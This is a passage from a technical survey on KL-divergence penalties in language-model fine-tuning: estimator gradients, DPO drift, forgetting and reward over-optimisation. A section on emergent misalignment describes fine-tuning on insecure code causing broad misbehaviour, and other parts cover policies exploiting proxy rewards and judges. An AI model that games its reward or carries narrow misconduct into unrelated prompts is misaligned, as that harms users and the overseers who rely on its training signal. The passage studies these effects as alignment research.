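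Putting K3 in the reward gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so training lowers the reverse KL and raises the forward KL. Near the reference, the two gradients almost cancel. Further away, the penalty can push in the wrong direction, as the refusal example shows. The numbers below are gradients with respect to the log odds of refusing, and a positive number means that the penalty lowers the refusal rate. As before, the reference refuses 1% of the time.

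| Policy refuses | K1 in reward (correct) | K1 in loss | K3 in loss | K3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0023 | 0 | −0.0090 | +0.0067 |
| 50% | +1.15 | 0 | +0.49 | +0.66 |
| 90% | +0.61 | 0 | +0.89 | −0.28 |

In the first row, the policy refuses too rarely. A correct penalty would raise the refusal rate, but K3 in the reward lowers it further. Refusals are ten times rarer under the policy than under the reference, so each one gets a K3 penalty of 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7 nats, which trains the policy to avoid them. In the last row, the same thing happens to answers, and the policy moves towards refusing everything.

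One simple fix is to put either estimate in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms. Another is to use K2, half the squared log ratio, in the loss. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient.

All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that K3 in the loss also becomes correct if the code multiplies it by the ratio of the output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. This ratio equals 1 at the moment of sampling, so it doesn't change the penalty's value, but its gradient supplies the missing term.

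### Token by token

The derivation so far treats an output as a single choice. In a text, an early token affects the divergences at later positions, so a correct gradient must weight each token by the log ratios of all the tokens after it as well as its own. Code that gives each token a separate loss omits the later log ratios. If a first token adds little to the penalty itself but leads to prefixes where the two models disagree strongly, such a loss corrects the later tokens and never discourages the first.

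K3 in the loss has this gap too. It reduces the forward KL at each prefix, but the prefixes come from the trained policy, whereas the forward KL over whole texts averages over prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole texts.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) computes the reverse KL exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, instead of using K1 or K3. This adds little computation, because the model already calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it removes the noise from using only the sampled token. But the loss is still separate for each token, so it misses each token's effect on later ones.

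### Which runs stayed stable

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with all four combinations. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their training algorithm compares each of five answers with the average of the other four.

| Configuration | Gradient on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
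| K1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable; Llama was stable only at β = 0.1 |
| K3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Training with K1 in the loss should behave like training with no penalty, and the stable runs did behave that way. Shah's team suggests that the added noise made the other runs unstable. They link the collapse that occurred with K3 in the reward to K3's high bias and variance. The push in the wrong direction, shown in the refusal example, is a more specific explanation for the collapse because it grows as an output becomes rarer.

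They then compared the two stable configurations on other tests, at β = 0.05. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss for both models:

| Model | Average relative gain on mathematics | Average relative gain on college physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

This is decent evidence that the correct gradient is the better default, but it doesn't show why. The same β doesn't penalise the two directions equally strongly, and a lower β improved accuracy in both configurations, so part of the gap could come from the strength of the penalty alone. The trained Qwen models had a lower forward KL with K3 in the loss, as expected from the derivation, but the team says this doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. In a separate test, a Qwen3 model predicted the inputs and outputs of code snippets, and it did best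 with no penalty.

A penalty helped more when the training data were stale. Large training runs often generate text with an older copy of the policy while updating the newer one, and none of the four configurations then has an unbiased gradient. Shah's team trained the Qwen3 model on number puzzles this way, with β = 0.005. Runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable, while runs with no penalty or either of the other two configurations became unstable.

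Tang and Munos found that the choice mattered little while the policy stayed close to its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of KL as the correct gradient did. This is expected, because the two directions of KL are nearly equal for small changes. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start much further apart. In that experiment, K3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only slightly, while the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily and gradients for whole texts reduced it faster.

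### What a forward penalty allows

Suppose training raises the rate of some behaviour from one in a billion to 90%, leaving everything else in proportion:

reverse: 0.9 · log(0.9/10⁻⁹) + 0.1 · log(0.1/1) ≈ 18.3 nats

forward: 10⁻⁹ · log(10⁻⁹/0.9) + 1 · log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats

Nearly all of the forward figure comes from cutting the other outputs to a tenth of their former probability, so it would be the same if the behaviour had started at one in a million or one in a trillion. The forward penalty mainly reflects how much the policy suppresses its old behaviour, and new behaviour hardly affects it.

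To find the optimum for a single choice, we maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ ρ(y)·log( ρ(y)/π(y) )

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so the derivative r(y) + β·ρ(y)/π(y) must have the same value λ for every output. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β·ρ(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

the formula by Wu and colleagues in the section on exact limits. It was known before anyone applied it to language models. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived it while studying AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, and showed that the program's search approximates this policy at each move.

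This optimum differs from an exponential tilt most for rare outputs with high rewards. If the best outputs earn at least g more than all the others, then λ − r is at least g for the others, so their total probability is at most β/g. With a pass/fail reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes at least 90% of the time as long as the reference has some chance of passing, however small. If the reference passes once in a billion attempts, the exponentially tilted policy at the same β passes 0.0022% of the time.

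Comparison with the reference policy still gives a limit of R/β, which is 10 nats here, but the limit now applies to the forward KL. The policy that maximises the forward-KL objective has a reverse KL of 18.3 nats. A developer who has used K3 in the loss therefore can't assume that R/β limits the reverse KL without checking that the finished model scores higher than the reference on the true regularized objective.

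A forward penalty protects existing behaviour much better than a reverse penalty does. Since λ is at most β above the highest reward, no output's probability can fall below β/(R + β) times its reference value. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that floor is 1/11, compared with 1/22,026 for the tilted policy. A developer who mainly wants to preserve refusals might reasonably prefer the forward penalty. Other factors also affect what survives. Shah and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that the variety of outputs depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and on how large the reward differences are relative to the reference probabilities.

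GRPO also rescales its rewards. Vojnovic and Yun work out where it settles when both features are present, leaving out its limit on the size of each update:

π(y) = ρ(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

A(y) is the output's average rescaled reward minus the policy's average. When a question has two possible answers and the groups are large, the better answer's final probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), however unlikely it was at first. This bound is 99.8% at β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when the analysis was written.

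With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. If the better answer always gets the higher reward, its final probability is at least 1 − β, or 96% when β = 0.04. If the reward is noisy and the better answer scores higher in only 60% of direct comparisons, the minimum falls to 80%.

Reverse KL would also offer little protection at so small a β. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no rescaling, its ratio bound is exp(25), about 72 billion. In practice, training may not reach either optimum, because reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that the policy produces, and a one-in-a-billion behaviour will almost certainly never appear in the samples. The forward optimum matters only if the behaviour first becomes common enough to sample, perhaps because training on something similar has made it more likely.

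### DPO has the formula but not the penalty

DPO avoids the choice of estimator because it never estimates a KL divergence. For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β·[ log( π(y⁺)/ρ(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The tilted policy's formula justifies this loss. If π is the tilted policy, the bracket times β equals the difference between the two rewards, and the unknown factor 1/z cancels.

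The same cancellation leaves the drift uncontrolled. If training divides the probabilities of both answers by 1,000, the loss doesn't change, and it doesn't determine where the freed probability should go. The requirement that all probabilities sum to 1 fixes the factor 1/z in the tilted policy, but answer pairs can determine that factor only if they cover everything the model might say.

Song and colleagues show that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimum only under global coverage, which caps the ratio of every possible policy's probabilities to the reference model's. Online reinforcement learning needs this cap only for policies within some KL limit of the reference, because its penalty, computed on fresh samples, keeps the policy within that limit.

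Their analysis also explains why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. This can be a good sign when neither answer is very good, because a network that generalises well may move the probability to better answers that aren't in the data. A network that generalises poorly may move it to worse ones.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang and colleagues raise a different problem. Let d be the log of how many times likelier the preferred answer is than the rejected one. Tilting changes it by the reward difference over β:

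d under the tilted policy = d under the reference + ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )/β

If the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the difference d between their log-probabilities (preferred minus rejected) is −4.6. With a reward difference of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises d by 0.3/0.1 = 3, to −1.6, so the rejected answer is still about five times as likely. Yang's team argues that in such cases DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback optimise different objectives. DPO rewards improvement over the reference, so its loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

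The paper's warning about the loss is right, but its claim about the objectives is too strong. The equation above holds whatever the sign of d, so the step from the tilted policy to DPO's loss is still valid. With enough data and full coverage, DPO would produce the same tilted policy, including its preference for the rejected answer. The paper acknowledges that this preference is the optimal trade-off between reward and KL.

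It also argues that DPO's gradient weakens as d rises towards zero, which could trap the policy on the wrong side of zero. In this example the gradient's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.39 by the time d reaches zero. The danger is real for long answers, because their log probabilities can differ by far more. If d starts at −50, the weight falls to 0.007 by the time d reaches zero.

The proposed remedy is to add a constraint that favours the preferred answer. In the example, raising d to zero requires changing the relative probabilities by 4.6 nats, whereas the tilted policy would change them by 3. A developer who enforces human preferences this way gives up the tilted policy's limits on drift.

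### Training without a reference penalty

Much recent training uses no KL penalty. Lambert says in the 2026 lecture that developers of early reasoning models often dropped it to improve learning, and that it is now disappearing from the training of agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. The GLM-5 recipe removes it "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. These are all published recipes, and the companies behind the leading closed models rarely describe theirs in such detail.

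Shah and colleagues note that critics of the KL penalty want the model to explore more freely, and that dropping the penalty saves memory because the code no longer has to keep a second model loaded. Lambert adds that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to hold the policy near its starting point.

Lambert's team measured the trade-off for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. The team's main difficulty was drift from the sampling policy, the copy of the model that generates the training text. That copy may be several updates old, and it often runs on different software that gives slightly different probabilities for the same weights. These differences build up over a long task. TMax became less stable beyond ten turns,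 but runs with fewer than five turns didn't have this problem.

The replacements therefore limit the distance from the sampling policy. DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates how much the trained policy differs from the sampling policy at each token and ignores the gradient from tokens where the difference is too large. GLM-5's IcePop and the permitted interval for log ratios in Kimi's recipe have much the same effect.

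Researchers still use the KL penalty where the reward is easier to exploit. Samuel and colleagues trained a Norwegian model with another language model as the judge, and kept the penalty because a large policy can quickly learn shortcuts that exploit a judge's scoring. In 67.5% of comparisons, native speakers judged the model more fluent than one trained on machine-translated answers. The experiment didn't isolate the penalty's contribution, and the researchers attribute the result mainly to training on the model's own outputs.

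A limit on distance from the sampling policy doesn't replace the limits derived from β, because the sampling policy is a recent copy of the trained one and changes with it. Even if each update can change the log probability of an output by at most 0.01, a thousand updates in the same direction could make that output 22,000 times as likely.

Without a penalty, the objective also gives the same value to all policies that earn the same reward. If the reward is a pass/fail test, a policy that always writes one obscure passing program scores the same as one that writes all the reference model's passing programs in the same relative proportions. Which policy training reaches then depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

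## Drift on prompts outside the training set

The tilted policy for one prompt depends only on the rewards and reference probabilities for that prompt. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts also changes its answers to others. The objective doesn't penalize drift on prompts outside the training set.

### Small drift in training, large drift elsewhere

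In the extreme case, a policy matches the reference on every training prompt and writes one fixed string y on all other prompts. Its KL from the reference is zero on the training prompts and log(1/ρ(y)) on the others, where ρ(y) is the probability the reference assigns to y. The latter can be hundreds of nats.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly that policy, but shared weights can have a similar effect. Suppose a network has one trainable weight θ that starts at zero. On prompt x, the network adds θ·f(x) to the log odds of some behaviour, where f(x) is fixed and measures how strongly the prompt activates the weight. On the training prompt, f(x) is 1, the reference model shows the behaviour half the time, and the reward is 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With β = 10, the exact optimum is θ = 1/β = 0.1. The behaviour's rate rises to 52.5%, and the KL is 0.00125 nats, within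 the variance bound R²/(8β²).

On a prompt outside the training set where f is 100 and the reference shows the behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, the same θ adds 10 to the log odds. This raises the rate to 69%, and the KL is 5.7 nats. An f of 100 would be unusual in a real network, which normalises its activations, but the objective does not rule it out. If f were 0, the rate on that prompt would not change, however far training moved θ.

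A KL limit carries over from training to use where the prompts overlap. If no prompt is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average KL in use is at most C times the average in training. If a prompt in use never occurs in training, C is infinite, so the bound gives no limit.

### A bound for the prompts actually tested

Measuring KL on the evaluation prompts avoids the problem. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove that if a benchmark scores each answer between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most the average of √(2·KL) over the benchmark's prompts. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit half as large, the average of √(KL/2). Under this tighter limit, an average KL of 0.02 nats means that accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. If the KL is 2 nats on every prompt, the limit is 100 percentage points and no longer constrains accuracy. Long answers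 can easily exceed 2 nats because the KL is summed over all their tokens.

Khan's team uses the theorem to explain why KL from the base model predicts forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before fine-tuning. But in their experiments they measured KL on prompts from the new task, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. They found that methods with a larger KL on the new task also led to more forgetting, but this empirical pattern needs a different explanation.

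### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most detailed case for this pattern. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model one new skill at a time: mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In all, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with the same level of skill on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost almost nothing on these benchmarks, while the supervised ones had lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the other benchmarks.

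The experiment on what predicts forgetting used a much smaller network that could label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was then trained on the digits alone, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct (so 2 is a valid label for an 8), and tested for how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Each method had about 500 runs, including checkpoints from partway through training. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

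| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weights, adjusted for importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations (L1 distance) | 0.52 |
| Weights (L1 distance) | 0.34 |

For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. The paper concludes that no other measure comes close to forward KL, but reverse KL is only slightly behind in the toy task.

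Two further experiments with the small network suggest that the final policy affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's predictions. A network trained to imitate a reinforcement-trained one showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting.

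### Why training on a model's own outputs stays close

The paper attributes the smaller KL to on-policy training, in which the model learns from outputs it has just produced. A test on the chemistry task supports this. Reinforcement learning that ignored failed answers kept the model about as close to the base model as GRPO did. An offline method that used failed answers from another model moved it about as far away as supervised training did.

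Among policies whose outputs always pass, the one closest to the starting policy in reverse KL is the starting policy restricted to its passing outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training converges to the closest always-passing policy the model can represent. The proof assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, which the paper notes is generally untrue of neural networks. It also assumes that each round fits the policy almost completely to its own passing outputs before sampling again.

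Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller than that and can lead to a different distribution. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, each with its own trainable score. It initially produces the first with probability 9% and the second with probability 1%. Both of these pass, and the third fails. The exact gradient raises the score of each passing output in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier one gains faster. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the first output is about 240 times as likely as the second, up from 9 times.

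Even so, the policy is 2.31 nats from its starting point, close to the minimum of 2.22 for that pass rate. Supervised training on a dataset containing only the second output would push the KL towards log(100), or 4.6 nats. On-policy training favours correct answers that were already likely, which keeps the KL low but reduces variety. The weaker claim that such training tends to stay close to the starting policy therefore doesn't depend on the theorem.

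### Tests on other models and tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. But across their models, methods and tasks, forward KL on the new task had a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting. Their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show how loose the relationship can be:

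| New task | Method | Forward KL on new task | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Number puzzles | Supervised, own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |

GRPO on number puzzles moved the model about 4 times as far as one kind of supervised training on general knowledge and about 12 times as far as the other, yet caused much less forgetting than either. KL distinguishes GRPO from supervised training within each task, but the same number of nats can correspond to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, so a developer couldn't use these figures to set one safe limit for all of them.

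The "own answers" rows also complicate the advice to choose a nearby target. The training data were correct answers sampled from the initial model, so they came from almost exactly the distribution the theorem identifies as closest. Training on this fixed set for two epochs still took the model far from where it started. A network trained on a finite sample from a target close to the reference can therefore still drift far from the reference.

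Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when Chen and colleagues regenerated the training answers at the start of each epoch. Khan's team got a similar benefit by training a new copy of the model on a mixture of answers, a quarter of them the originals and the rest collected from ten checkpoints of a supervised run. Standard supervised training lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a science test from 84.1% to 53.2%, while training on the mixture lowered it only to 83.1%.

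*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, February 2026) reports a less favourable test, in which models were trained to absorb new documents. It compares KL on the training documents with losses in instruction-following and mathematics. For invented news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54, but for biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation used only six models, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. None of the methods was reinforcement learning, so the test also leaves out the contrast that makes KL look most predictive. The results are weak evidence against the pattern that larger KL goes with larger losses, but they show that it can't be assumed to hold when a model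 learns facts instead of skills.

Theory offers a partial explanation for the difference between the methods. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a policy that puts weight w on an old behaviour and 1 − w on a new one. If the two never overlap, supervised training on new examples alone has a loss of

log( 1/(1 − w) ) + a term that doesn't depend on w

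so the loss keeps falling until w reaches zero and the old behaviour is gone. Minimising reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours keeps the old one, but this assumes that the target already includes it. The model also has no prompts. A real language model can answer a mathematics question in a new way and still write poems as before, so the theory doesn't explain how training on one kind of prompt damages answers to another.

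### Measuring change outside the task

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on 50,000 mathematics problems and measured directly how much their next-token predictions changed on five mathematics tests and seven unrelated ones. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL of the original and trained models from an equal mixture of both. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, so its values aren't comparable with the KL figures above.

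Change on the unrelated tests went with forgetting in all five models, and did so more consistently than change on the mathematics tests. This is unsurprising, since the researchers measured forgetting on those same unrelated tests, and many of the data points are checkpoints from the same runs. The more informative result is how differently the methods spread their changes:

| Model | Training method | Change on mathematics (0.01 nats) | Change on other tests (0.01 nats) | Ratio of outside to inside | Accuracy on other tests (points) |
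|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | 7.43 | 2.80 | 0.38 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 2.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Distillation from Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 1.55 | 3.47 | −1.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 6.92 | 2.95 | 0.43 | −2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from its supervised version | 6.67 | 2.57 | 0.39 | −4.14 |

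Across the four models in the paper's main comparison, the ratio ranged from 0.067 to 0.113 for reinforcement learning and from 0.341 to 0.426 for supervised training. Reinforcement learning changed the models less on mathematics than supervised training did, and a smaller share of that change carried over to other tasks.

The third row shows the problem from the one-weight example in a real model. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. This student changed less on mathematics than either of the other two versions of the same model, but about six times as much as the reinforcement-trained version on other prompts. A developer who checked only mathematics prompts would have wrongly picked the student as the safest.

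Both distilled students learned from text they had written themselves, so on-policy sampling alone didn't prevent forgetting. The 8-billion-parameter student forgot more than the supervised model that taught it. When Xu and colleagues used a reinforcement-trained teacher instead, the student kept its accuracy on the other tests. Forgetting therefore also depends on what the training signal pushes the student toward. A larger base model differs from the student on every subject, and training the student to match it on mathematics can also transfer some of the differences on other subjects.

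Evolution strategies train a model without computing a gradient. They make random changes to all the weights, score each altered copy, and move the model towards the changes that did well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned four tasks in sequence, with no KL penalty in either method. After the first task, number puzzles, accuracy was about equal (75.1% and 74.5%), but evolution strategies had the smaller KL on that task (0.21 nats against 0.38), so they looked more conservative by the usual measure.

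Evolution strategies drifted more than GRPO on prompts outside the training set. Training on mathematics shifted answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO. Over the whole sequence, the average ratio of off-task to on-task KL was 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO. Each method was run only three times, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Evolution strategies lost 3.7 points on a general-knowledge test and gained 2.2 on instruction-following, while GRPO gained 0.8 on general knowledge and lost 1.3 on instruction-following.

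Hoy and colleagues explain the broader drift as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward, so nothing corrects random movement along them. If the step size is α, the model has d weights, and each of T steps tests N altered copies, the squared distance the weights travel grows as

α²·d·T / N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. These are roughly 90 times the distances for GRPO. Changes that don't affect the reward on one task can still affect answers on another, and these effects may not show up in a KL measured only on the first task.

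### Emergent misalignment and where to apply the penalty

Forgetting is a fairly mild form of drift on prompts outside the training set. Emergent misalignment is more serious. Fine-tuning a model on narrow misconduct, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts too. A KL penalty is an obvious defence, but which drift it prevents depends on the prompts used to compute it.

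The simplest choice is to penalize KL on the fine-tuning data. Suppose every example shows a behaviour that the reference produces once in a million outputs, and the developer adds β times the reverse KL to the ordinary supervised loss. If q is the behaviour's new rate and everything else stays in proportion, the loss is lowest where

1/q = β · ( log odds of q − log odds of one in a million )

At β = 0.1 the model adopts the behaviour 69% of the time, and at β = 1 it does so 9% of the time. The formula does not depend on whether the behaviour is harmful, so a penalty strong enough to block insecure code would equally block a harmless file format that the reference rarely writes.

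Padmanabhan and colleagues saw a cost of this kind when they added a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to fine-tuning on the news articles. The penalty preserved nearly all of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematical skill. The model scored 37.2% before training, 36.2% after training with the penalty, and 23.9% after training without it. But the penalty also reduced how much the model learned from the news. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 26.4% to 37.4% with the penalty and to 44.6% without it. The penalty didn't protect instruction-following in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score fell from 85.3% to 64.9% with the penalty and to 68.1% without it.

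In reinforcement learning the penalty made less difference. Chen's team ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and the balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Their tests for forgetting included two sets of safety prompts. Sampling from the current policy seems to have provided most of the protection against forgetting, but it may not do so when the reward favours misconduct.

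In Padmanabhan's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning mainly damaged the skills that post-training had added (instruction-following, mathematics and coding) and largely spared those the models already had after pretraining. Across tasks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests largely during post-training, so refusal could be similarly easy to lose, although these experiments didn't test it.

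A developer can instead compute the penalty on a separate set of ordinary prompts and leave the fine-tuning task unpenalized. The model can then learn the task freely while the penalty directly limits side effects. If the reference model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers to such prompts and the average KL there is at most 0.05 nats, the fine-tuned model can misbehave in at most 2.3%. This limit covers only prompts like those in the set. The penalty also doesn't remove misconduct learned from the fine-tuning data, so a prompt that resembles those data could still trigger it.

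The protection also lasts only while the penalty is applied. If fine-tuning later continues on the same data without the penalty, the objective no longer distinguishes a model that misbehaves only on the narrow task from one that misbehaves everywhere. Whether the model becomes broadly misaligned then depends on which of the two is easier for gradient descent to reach, and an earlier KL measurement doesn't show which that is.

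## What a small KL divergence says about the intended objective

The limits so far all concern distance from the reference policy. Developers want a policy that does better on the true reward, but training can only measure a proxy. If extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference policy, a small KL divergence limits how much the true reward can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement.

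### The square-root law

By the free-energy inequality, no policy's regularized objective can exceed β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)]. This holds for every positive β, including values that nobody used in training, so we can choose whichever gives the best limit. Write b for that free choice and measure rewards from their mean under the reference. Then for any policy π,

gain ≤ b · KL + b · log E_ρ[ exp( (r − mean)/b ) ]

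where the gain is π's average reward minus the reference's. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_ρ[exp(s(r − mean))] is at most s²σ²/2 for every number s, positive or negative. Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The last term is then at most σ²/(2b), and the sum is smallest at b = σ/√(2·KL), which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

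A KL divergence of half a nat allows a reward gain of at most one σ, 2 nats allows two, and 8 nats allows four, so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how π was found. If rewards under the reference have somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails, the limit rises by a term proportional to the KL divergence. Tilting a Gaussian reward reaches the square-root limit exactly, which may be why Bai and colleagues saw reward grow roughly with the square root of KL during training.

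The same argument applies to −r, so the true reward can't fall by more than σ√(2·KL) either. At 0.02 nats the largest possible drop is 0.2σ, which is a real safety guarantee, but at 50 nats the limit is 10σ.

We can also apply the law to the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter σₑ, then

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σₑ · √(2·KL)

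With σₑ = 0.5, a policy that gains 2 units of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 2 nats has gained at least 1 unit of true reward. A small KL divergence therefore protects against a flawed reward if σₑ is small. Rare, large errors get less protection than their standard deviation suggests, because their σₑ is much larger. For example, an error of 1 unit on one output in a million has a standard deviation of 0.001, but its smallest valid σₑ is 0.19.

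If the proxy and the true reward are jointly Gaussian under the reference model, exponentially tilting that model by the proxy raises the expected true reward by their correlation times σ√(2·KL), where σ is the true reward's standard deviation. If the correlation is positive, this gain keeps growing as the KL increases. In practice the true reward often rises and then falls, so real reward models must have errors that the Gaussian model doesn't capture.

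### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model played the part of the true reward. It labelled the data for training a proxy, and the researchers then optimised the proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first in proportion to √KL, then flattened and fell. With d = √KL, their formula for reinforcement learning is

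gold gain = d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain is back to zero at log d = a/b, where d is e times larger and KL about 7.4 times larger. A policy whose gold score peaks at 10 nats is therefore no better than its reference at 74.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

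Gao and colleagues found that, at each level of KL divergence, training with a KL penalty gave a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. So in their setup, a developer could have done as well on the gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence.

They varied the amount of preference data too, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. If the dataset contains M comparisons and the policy's divergence is at most K nats, then

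gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K is the square-root law. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the top admissible response among those compared, and the largest of N Gaussian draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p = 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons support 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2σ, while three million support 11 nats and at most 4.7σ.

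To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits were still good when a third of the labels were wrong, and when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting.

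This is good evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M without the root explained 99.0% for the same proxy and fit slightly better than the root with noisy labels. The root was clearly the better fit only for the two larger proxies. The experiment also reached only about 8 nats by the usual best-of-n formula, and it trained no policies. The larger DPO model in the experiment by Song and colleagues was 69 nats from its reference.

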